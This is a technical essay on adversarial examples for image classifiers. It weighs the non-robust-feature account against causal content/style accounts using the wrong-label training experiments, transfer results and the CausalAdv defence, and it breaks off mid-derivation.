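# Do causal accounts of adversarial examples predict more than the non-robust-feature account?

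## Two explanations of adversarial examples and what would tell them apart

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it to fool GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network. They shifted the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the network's scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People see no difference between the two pictures, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints both pictures with these scores.

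Many kinds of classifier share this weakness. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different architecture or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. Over the years they have proposed many explanations for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to networks storing more features than they have dimensions.

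Two other explanations start from what a classifier learns from its data. According to the non-robust-feature account, proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can overturn, and classifiers use these patterns because they help predict the label. According to the causal account, which several groups have put forward in different versions, classifiers rely on "style", meaning aspects of an image, such as lighting or background, that do not cause its label. The two accounts overlap a good deal, and it is an open question whether the causal account is a rival theory or restates the first in different terms.

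### What an attacker may change

A perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image and the original. The perturbation set contains every change the attacker can make, usually all those no larger than some size ε. Size depends on the norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value.

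The choice of norm affects which perturbations an attacker may make. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ size 0.01, ℓ2 size about 0.55 and ℓ1 size about 31. Shifting just one value by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 in all three norms. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 allows the first change but not the second, while an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows only the second.

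Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the perturbation set into training. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that keep the loss L, a measure of error, low on average over images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep it low after the attacker has done their worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

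Here 𝒟 is the data distribution and 𝒮 the perturbation set. The inner maximisation is the attack on a single image. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back if it has left the permitted set. The outer minimisation is the training, which updates θ on the perturbed images instead of the originals.

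A model that brought this loss close to zero would withstand every perturbation in 𝒮, but it could still fail on perturbations outside 𝒮. Mądry and colleagues wanted 𝒮 to capture which images look alike to people. They used an ℓ∞ ball and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to later research.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that takes an image and returns a number, whether or not the number means anything to a person. They rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

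$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho$$

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if a correlation of at least γ survives the worst perturbation in a specified set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. In this framework, a classifier is a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training rewards features only for their usefulness, while the adversarial objective penalises reliance on features whose correlation with the label an attacker can reverse.

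For a linear feature, f(x) = w·x plus a constant, one can work out the second condition by hand. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves each pixel value by ε against the sign of its weight, and so lowers y·f by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. The worst ℓ2 perturbation lowers it by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w. Take two features of a 3,072-value image, both with usefulness 0.6. One puts a weight of size 0.02 on every value, and the other puts a weight of 3 on a single value. Ignoring the limits on how dark or bright a pixel can get, their correlations with the label after the worst perturbation are:

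| Feature | ℓ∞ attacker, ε = 0.03 | ℓ2 attacker, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Small weight on every value | −1.24 | 0.32 |
| Large weight on one value | 0.51 | −0.15 |

Each feature is robust against one attacker and non-robust against the other. Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation set, which people choose. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point when they call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. In a simplified model with data drawn from two Gaussians, they prove that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances natural to the data and the ℓ2 distance that limits the attacker. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions.

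None of these definitions includes a causal term. Usefulness is an average over image-label pairs, so it is the same for any process that produces the same distribution of pairs.

Ilyas and colleagues also allow that their account may not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples that do not add or remove non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

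### Causal graphs, content and style

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the knob affects the gas level, the gas level and the igniter affect the flame, and the flame affects the meat. An intervention sets a variable, or changes the mechanism that produces it, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match is an intervention on the flame. The gas level and the igniter no longer affect the flame, but the flame still affects the meat. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which change its mechanism, as a half-blocked gas pipe would.

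A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict birth rates across Europe reasonably well. Economic development may affect both, in which case releasing more storks would not produce more babies. Data on storks and births alone cannot show which explanation is right, because storks causing births, births attracting storks, and a common cause could all produce the same data. The stork count is a useful feature in all three cases, as Ilyas and colleagues define the term.

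A collider is a variable with two causes, and knowing its value can make those causes informative about each other even when they are otherwise independent. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, a post on graphical models, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A sprinkler comes on at random, regardless of the weather, and either the sprinkler or rain makes the grass wet. Suppose each happens on 30% of days. Seeing the sprinkler on doesn't change the chance of rain. But on a day when the grass is wet, the chance of rain is about 59% before anyone checks the sprinkler, 100% if the sprinkler turns out to be off, and 30% if it is on.

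Causal accounts divide the factors behind an image into content, which determines the label, and style, which does not cause it. Papers define this division differently. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies training on altered copies of images, such as crops or recoloured versions. It defines content as whatever the alterations leave unchanged and style as whatever may change, and content may cause style. The division therefore depends on the choice of alterations, much as robustness depends on the choice of perturbation set.

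Other authors sort the factors by how they relate to the label or to the setting of the picture, and they do not always agree. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) lists texture, along with shape, among the features that the label produces, while *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives texture as an example of style.

### Two graphs behind "spurious correlation"

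The phrase "spurious correlation" is also loose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define it informally in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* as a model's dependence on something in the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. In causal writing on adversarial examples, it usually means a statistical link between the label and something that does not cause the label. At least two quite different causal graphs produce such a link.

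In the first graph, from Zhang and colleagues, content and style both have arrows to the image, and content also has an arrow to the label. Style is independent of content, and the image is a collider. Style therefore carries no information about the label over the whole dataset, and becomes informative only once the image is known. For example, let content and style each be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, let the "image" be their sum, and let the label equal the content. Style alone predicts the label no better than chance. But when the image is 1, style determines the label, because the label must be 1 minus the style.

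This graph only partly fits the non-robust-feature account. If style is independent of the label, then E[y·f] = E[y]·E[f] = 0 for any feature f that depends on style alone, because features have mean zero. Such a feature is not useful, so only features that mix style with content can be useful non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions include such mixtures, which combine a useful robust part with a useless non-robust part, though these are not quite what they have in mind.

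The link in the first graph also requires the image to leave some doubt about its content. In the toy case, a sum of 0 or 2 reveals the content, so style adds nothing for those images. Style likewise adds nothing when a photograph shows its content beyond doubt.

In the second graph, from Ilse and colleagues, a hidden confounder ties style to the label. In their example of cow and camel photographs, the country where a picture was taken affects both the animal and the landscape, so a classifier can learn to read pasture as "cow" and then misclassify a cow in the desert. Suppose half the photographs come from a country where 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the landscapes are pasture, the other half come from a country where both figures are 10%, and animal and landscape are independent within each country. A photograph of pasture then shows a cow 82% of the time. With cow and pasture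 coded as +1, and camel and desert as −1, the landscape has usefulness 0.64, even without conditioning on the image. If photographers chose the landscape by coin toss and moved the animals there, this would remove the arrow from country to landscape, and the usefulness would fall to zero.

Other papers change the second graph. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023), the hidden common causes affect the content itself. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) treats unknown confounders as an obstacle to finding the features that matter for robustness.

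In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) explain adversarial examples directly by a confounder. Pictures of the digit 1 contain many vertical edges, so a classifier can identify the digit by counting edges without learning its shape. An attacker who alters the edges will then fool it. Tang and colleagues propose that non-robust features are such confounding effects. They also argue that the earlier approach is circular, because using adversarial examples to identify non-robust features only leads back to adversarial perturbations.

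The complaint is partly fair, because the formula doesn't specify what the features look like. But the formula doesn't refer to an attack on any particular model, and every useful feature in a dataset could have turned out to be robust. Tang and colleagues' own argument is circular. They stipulate that a valid perturbation doesn't change the image's causal effect on the label, and infer that a successful attack must work through the confounding effect. Given that stipulation, no adversarial example could count as evidence against their account.

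Veitch and colleagues work out, for text, how the difference between causal graphs matters in practice. When someone predicts a film's star rating from a review, both the rating and the genre shape the words. The predictions of a model that ignores genre will then be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. When someone predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, the words affect the votes. If a confounder links the review's tone to those votes, the predictions of a model that ignores tone will be independent of tone across all reviews. The two conditions generally conflict, and training a model to meet the wrong one can fail or discard useful information. A causal account that specifies the graph can therefore predict which remedy should work, which is not possible from the definition of usefulness alone.

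### What counts as predicting more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long dispute over when evidence favours a theory. The early literature distinguished predictions from accommodations by whether anyone had already verified the consequence when the theory was formed. Timing alone proved to be a poor test. One refinement is to check whether the theorist built the theory to fit the evidence. Another, from the philosopher Alan Musgrave, is to count a consequence as novel if the best rival theory does not share it. Astronomers already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein explained it, but it still favoured relativity because Newtonian mechanics did not straightforwardly yield it.

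The main test is Musgrave's criterion, which suits a comparison between two accounts. For each experiment, we check whether the accounts imply the same result, whether they imply opposite results, or whether only one implies a result. A result that both accounts imply cannot favour the causal account, even if causal language describes it naturally. If replacing the causal terms with "useful non-robust feature" doesn't change what follows, the causal account has only introduced a new name. A result that only one account implies supports that account, provided it didn't need an extra assumption to imply it.

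The two accounts can have opposite implications because whether a feature is robust doesn't determine whether it is content or style. The landscape behind a cow, for example, is style, but it is also a robust feature because no small perturbation turns a pasture into a desert. The fine texture of the cow's coat is content, since it belongs to the animal, but a small perturbation may well overwrite it.

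The second part of the test is whether anyone stated the implication before seeing the result. Philosophers disagree about how much this should matter. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. Colin Howson pointed out that if you estimate the share of black tickets in an urn entirely from a set of draws, those same draws can strongly support your estimate. Patrick Maher countered with an example in which one person correctly predicts 99 coin flips and another recites the results afterwards. Most people would trust only the first person to predict the hundredth flip.

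There is a more specific reason to ask this about adversarial examples. In Howson's urn example, the model is settled and only one number has to be estimated, but the boundary between content and style can be revised. An author who sees an unwelcome result can move texture from one side to the other. Results can count against a causal account if its author names the style factors and the graph in advance, but not if "style" means whatever the attack turned out to change. Proponents of the non-robust-feature account have a similar obligation. They accept that some adversarial examples have other origins, so they have to say beforehand which results would show useful features at work.

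## Learning from adversarial images with wrong labels

The best-known evidence for the non-robust-feature account comes from experiments that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They trained networks only on images that seemed to have the wrong labels, yet the networks learned to recognise ordinary photographs. To make such an image, they might alter a photograph of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, then label the altered photograph "cat". A second network trained on thousands of these images could learn to recognise real cats if the alterations added patterns that photographs of cats really contain, but it would learn nothing about real cats if they only exploited a quirk of the first network.

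The experiments used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes of animal.

### Building the datasets

Ilyas and colleagues first built a "robust dataset", which they wanted to contain only robust features. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 0.5. The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier, which works from a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Call this list g(x). For each training image x with label y, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps, until its list roughly matched that of x:

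$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

They saved the result, x_r, with the label y. Since they chose the starting image without regard to y, whatever remains of it should not help to predict y. Only the features that the robust network uses should do so. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks on each dataset and attacked them on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

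| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing the data alone raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. But the robust dataset gave much less protection than adversarial training.

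The two wrong-label datasets came from attacks on a ResNet-50 with standard training. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network predict it, limiting the change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label. They drew the target at random for each image in the random-target dataset, and used the class listed after the image's true class in the fixed-target dataset, so every cat was labelled "deer". To a person, the altered images look the same as the originals, so the labels look wrong.

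The choice of target matters because it changes how robust features correlate with the new labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can move by only 0.1. The labels are coded the same way. If the labels are random, the average product of feature and label is 0 before the attack and can reach 0.1 after it, which creates a weak but correct association. If the labels are swapped, the average is −1 before the attack and still −0.9 after it, so a network that relied on this feature would learn to call cats dogs. A non-robust feature can agree with the new label in both cases because the attacker can reverse it.

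### What the networks learned

Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on ordinary photographs with their true labels. These were the accuracies they reported in 2019:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

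Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because dogs make up 118 of its 203 ImageNet categories. If the test set keeps those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. A network wouldn't learn to do that from either wrong-label dataset, but the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.

The fixed-target result is more surprising. The network could have fitted its training data by learning to label things that look like cats as "deer", which would have made it fail on ordinary photographs. To measure this, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 network against shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat. It matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of test images and the true labels on 43.7%. When they built the dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network instead, the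 figures were 65.5% for the shifted labels and 5.8% for the true ones. A small perturbation couldn't move the features that the robust network used, so the altered images contained little information about their new class.

Other groups have reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10, though its size varies. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 46.8% accuracy with random targets and 21.9% with fixed ones. The replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* got 62.0% and 33.4%.

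### Transfer between architectures

According to the non-robust-feature account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because useful features are properties of the data. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same features, so a perturbation that reverses a feature for one network will often reverse it for another.

Comparing architectures is one way to test this. Suppose an architecture readily learns the non-robust features that ResNet-50 uses. After training on the fixed-target dataset made from ResNet-50, it should do well on ordinary photographs, because those features are the only ones in the dataset that help. If it is trained on the original data instead, ResNet-50's adversarial examples should often fool it, because it will rely on the same features. Architectures that are more accurate after wrong-label training should therefore be more vulnerable to transferred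 attacks.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. As expected, ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned better from the wrong-label data. The pattern also appeared when they counted an attack as successful only if the second network predicted the attacker's target class.

There are only five data points, and some architectures may be better at picking up faint patterns of any kind, which could raise both numbers. Still, quirks that the networks share would not easily explain the result, because they could account for transfer but wouldn't help a network classify unaltered photographs.

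Springer and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training, then tested the resulting images on ordinary networks with other architectures. Targeted attacks mostly failed to transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50, but they transferred far more often from one trained to resist very small perturbations, of ℓ2 size about 1/16. The features that networks share most widely seem to be slightly robust ones, rather than the most fragile.

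### What causal accounts implied

At least two causal accounts of image classification are older than these experiments. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) treat classification as inferring causes from effects. For example, a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the page, and a classifier has to infer the intention from the marks. They argue that the forward process, from cause to effect, stays the same when the mix of causes changes, while a learned inverse may not hold outside the training distribution. Inverse problems can also be unstable, so that a tiny change to the effect produces a large change in the inferred cause. They describe adversarial examples as failures of this kind.

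Kilbertus and colleagues propose searching through possible causes, running each one through a model of the forward process, and accepting a label only if the output matches the image. They prove that this procedure can't be fooled if the forward model is exactly right and the set of causes is finite. This is a prediction about defences, not about wrong-label training. The argument doesn't imply that a perturbation contains information about the target class, or that some architectures will share more weaknesses than others. If networks merely behaved erratically outside their training data, one might even expect wrong-label training to fail. Kilbertus and colleagues didn't draw that conclusion, so the 2019 results don't refute them.

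Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, divide the factors behind an image into "core" features, whose distribution within a class stays stable, and "style" features, whose distribution within a class can shift. In one experiment, a network learned to detect glasses from photographs in which people with glasses had lower image quality. Its error rate was about 2% on similar photographs and 65% on photographs with the opposite link between glasses and image quality. But their method protects against changes in style. They contrast this with protecting against all distributions within a small distance of the training data, an aim they consider suitable for adversarial examples. Their account doesn't imply anything about wrong-label training either.

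Zhang and colleagues discussed the wrong-label result in 2021, two years after its publication, and called it consistent with their causal graph. They reason that a network can do well by learning the link between style and label, even without any genuine information about content. In their graph, however, style alone carries no information about the label, so a network that had learned only style would score 10% on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. The networks of Ilyas and colleagues scored 43.7% and 63.3%, so they must have learned something about content.

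Zhang and colleagues could reply that the networks use features that mix style with content. The fixed-target dataset rules out the simplest mixture, which adds a useful robust part to a useless fragile part. As Engstrom and colleagues point out, the attack would change only the useless part, so the useful part would still match the original class and the network would learn to associate it with the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues could also count small predictive patterns as content, but that would contradict their assumption that the attack leaves content unchanged.

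A graph in which a confounder links style to the label explains the experiment better, because a network that learned only style could then beat chance. But a small perturbation must also be able to change those style factors. A style factor that predicts the label and that a small perturbation can reverse is just a useful non-robust feature. The confounder adds a claim about where the correlation came from, which wrong-label training doesn't test.

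Springer and colleagues have some evidence on whether non-robust features are style. They distinguish fragile patterns that are artefacts of the dataset from fragile patterns that are parts of larger, recognisable ones, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained networks on wrong-label data and tested them on images built like those in the robust dataset, in which only robust features should be useful. Networks that had learned only artefacts should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random targets scored between 21% and 23% on these images, and networks trained with fixed targets scored between 11% and 14%. The fixed-target scores are barely above the 10% expected by chance, but any reliance on robust features would have pushed them below it. With nine classes of ImageNet animals, where chance is about 11%, the fixed-target networks scored between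 22% and 24%. At least some non-robust features therefore seem to belong to the animal itself, which makes them content rather than style.

### Leaked features and attacks that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to Ilyas and colleagues in August 2019, and two of them test how far the result holds. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the networks had learned from non-robust features. As the cat-and-dog example shows, an attack towards a random target can give robust features a weak correlation with the new label. Goh took ten linear features from a robust classifier, confirmed mathematically that they were robust, and trained a linear classifier on those features alone. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-target data, but only 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target data.

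The 23.5% should be compared with 63.3%, the total accuracy for CIFAR-10. Goh compares it with 88%, which is the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet and makes the leak look smaller. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more. Part of the random-target result therefore doesn't come from non-robust features. The fixed-target result doesn't have this problem, because its robust features point to the wrong class, and Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly explain most of it. The fixed-target accuracy of 43.7% is thus better evidence for the non-robust-feature account than the random-target accuracy of 63.3%.

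Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. Besides the network f under attack, Nakkiran trained ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ that differed only in their random starting weights. The attack then looked for a perturbed image x′ that made f predict the target class t while the other ten kept predicting the true class y:

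$$\min_{x'}\; L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

This attack still fooled f about 99% of the time. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained network and used them to repeat the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255 and the ℓ2 limit was 2.5.

| Attack | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training | Accuracy on shifted labels after training |
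|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring examples taught the new network nothing useful about the target class. It simply learned the shifted labels.

Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise when a network is trained on data that, by any reasonable definition, have no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and be robust to very large perturbations. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust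 if training stopped after one pass through the data.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that such examples don't contradict their account. As long as some attacks work through useful features, removing a model's flaws won't be enough to make it robust. They also added Nakkiran's non-transferring dataset to their plot of transfer against learning, and it fell on the existing trend. This supports their account well because someone else designed the attack to challenge it.

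In their reply, they also argue, less convincingly, that networks trained on fixed-target data rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, citing the 43.7% against 16.2%. But with Nakkiran's ordinary ℓ∞ attack, the network matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones (40.4% to 23.7%), so the attack evidently affects which features the network relies on more.

Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that agrees with it on all real images but changes greatly when those images are altered slightly. This function meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, so every dataset with a robust feature has non-robust ones too. If that is right, we learn little about a dataset from the existence of non-robust features. The testable claim is that ordinary attacks change features that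 a second network can learn and then use on unaltered photographs.

### Sorting attacks with an ensemble

Nakkiran showed that non-transferring examples exist, but not how often ordinary attacks produce them. Jennifer Crawford and colleagues measured this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, published in January 2026. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. If an attack changes features of the data, the averaged prediction should shift too, because networks trained from different starting points tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. If it hardly shifts, they classify the example as an adversarial bug, meaning that the attack exploited something peculiar to one network.

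Their score compares the averaged prediction f̃ for the original image x with that for the adversarial image x′:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between ordinary images of the original class and those of the target class. A score of 1 means that the copies' class probabilities differ as much between the two versions as they do, on average, between ordinary images from the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a bug. There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, so the paper reports several cut-offs.

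With 0.10 as the cut-off, these were the shares of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that looked like bugs:

| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training on robust dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 40.3% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 9.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – |

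Weak attacks on an ordinary network mostly find bugs, and strong ones almost always change features. Bugs still exist at 8/255 despite the 0.2% figure, since Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for nearly every image at that limit. An ordinary attack with the same limit evidently goes on to change features, probably because doing so lowers its loss further. Attacks on adversarially trained networks switch to changing features at much larger perturbations.

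One could object that the score decides the question by definition, because it counts transfer between copies as proof that features are involved. All the copies have the same architecture, so the score would also count a quirk of that architecture as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for other differences between the two kinds of attack.

In one test they applied the random changes used in training, such as flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour, to images they had already attacked. A network trained with these changes should rely on features that survive them. After the changes, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's target label, compared with only 3.9% of the images built not to transfer, 85.7% of which went back to the label of the original photograph. New networks trained on the non-transferring images also learned almost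 nothing, with accuracies of 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed ones.

The bugs also occur at sharp dips in the loss, where a small random change to the image raises the loss steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low under small changes to the network's weights, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it didn't make the features themselves more robust. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change them was 0.38 with or without this method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

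Crawford and colleagues also used the score to investigate the robust dataset. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, their adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while a network with ordinary training on the robust dataset kept only 2.0%. Most of the successful attacks at this strength changed non-robust features, which the robust dataset was supposed to have removed. Only 9.6% looked like bugs, though bugs had seemed a likely reason for the low accuracy because ordinary training does nothing to prevent them.

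To check this, they used the new network to build another robust dataset. The images looked much like the random photographs the procedure started from, as they do when it uses an ordinary network. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made of smaller non-robust ones, which fits the results of Springer and colleagues. An image that contains a whole dog also contains the texture of its nose, and a network trained in the ordinary way can rely on that texture. Filtering the data for robust features therefore can't force a network to use them as a whole. This weakens the original interpretation of the robust dataset, but not the wrong-label results.

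### What the bugs mean for each account

Bugs limit the scope of the non-robust-feature account. A defender could dismiss any inconvenient attack as a bug, but the account also implies that three separately measured properties should occur together. Attacks that transfer should also help a new network learn about the target class, and they should survive the changes that the network learned to ignore in training. So far, these properties have occurred together on CIFAR-10. An attack that transferred widely but didn't help a new network learn about the target class would count against the account.

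Bugs are harder to reconcile with the claim that adversarial examples come from reliance on style. The graph of Zhang and colleagues can represent bugs, since it has an arrow from the network's parameters to the perturbation. But they explain why attacks succeed by saying that the network has learned a correlation between style and label, and there is no sign of such a correlation in the data for the non-transferring examples. Zhang and colleagues also hold that small attacks leave style itself unchanged and alter only its association with the label. Any successful attack does that, whether or not it transfers, so their graph can't be used to tell the two kinds apart.

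Nakkiran's black and white images do not support the causal account, because overfitting is enough to explain them. The pixel noise is style, and the network could fit the wrong labels only by memorising it. But the noise is independent of the label in the process that generates the images. The two are linked only by chance in one training sample, which requires no confounder or collider.

The older argument of Kilbertus and colleagues fits the bugs better. They expected a learned inverse to be unstable, so that tiny changes to an image could cause large errors, and they didn't assume that those changes meant anything. But their argument doesn't explain why strong ordinary attacks so often produce images that another network can learn from.

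## A causal graph that leads back to adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues drew their collider graph mainly to design a defence, CausalAdv. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality* (ICLR 2022), attributes adversarial vulnerability to networks' focus on spurious correlations between label and style. If the graph contributes to the defence's success, that success could be evidence for the causal account.

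### From the graph to a loss

The graph contains content C, style S, the image X, its label Y, a perturbation E and the altered image X̃, which combines X and E. The image, the label and the network's parameters θ cause the perturbation. Removing arrows into E represents weaker attackers. An attacker who doesn't know θ makes a black-box attack, and one who ignores X has to find a single perturbation that works on every image.

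Attacked and ordinary images differ by an intervention on E. Fixing E at zero is a hard intervention and gives the ordinary data. An attack is a soft intervention, because E still depends on the image, the label and the network, but through a new mechanism:

$$E_{adv}=\arg\max_{E'\in\mathbb{B}}\ \ell\big(h(X+E';\theta),\,Y\big)$$

Here h is the classifier, ℓ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, and 𝔹 is the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues had already put this search inside their training loss. The intervention changes the perturbation but not the style.

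Zhang and colleagues then compare how the label depends on an ordinary image and on an attacked one. They write P_θ for probabilities under attack and split both distributions by style:

$$P(Y|X)=\sum_s P(s|X)\,P(Y|X,s),\qquad P_\theta(Y|\tilde X)=\sum_s P_\theta(s|\tilde X)\,P_\theta(Y|\tilde X,s)$$

An attack could change P(s|X), the probability of a style given the image, or P(Y|X,s), the link between style and label for a given image. An invisible perturbation can't change the style much, so the paper concludes that attacks exploit the link.

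The expansion is just the law of total probability, which holds for any variable. It singles out style only because style was the variable chosen for the sum, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the graph. If we summed over content instead, and content fixes the label, the link between content and label couldn't change. The same reasoning would then attribute the attack's whole effect to a change in what the image reveals about its content.

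CausalAdv tries to bring the two distributions together, both overall and for each style:

$$\min_{\theta}\; d\big(P(Y|X),P_\theta(Y|\tilde X)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\,d\big(P(Y|X,s),P_\theta(Y|\tilde X,s)\big)$$

The function d measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ is the weight given to style. Since these distances are usually impossible to calculate, Zhang and colleagues bound them using the classifier's errors on ordinary and attacked images. After some simplification, they get a loss that a network can minimise on average over the training data:

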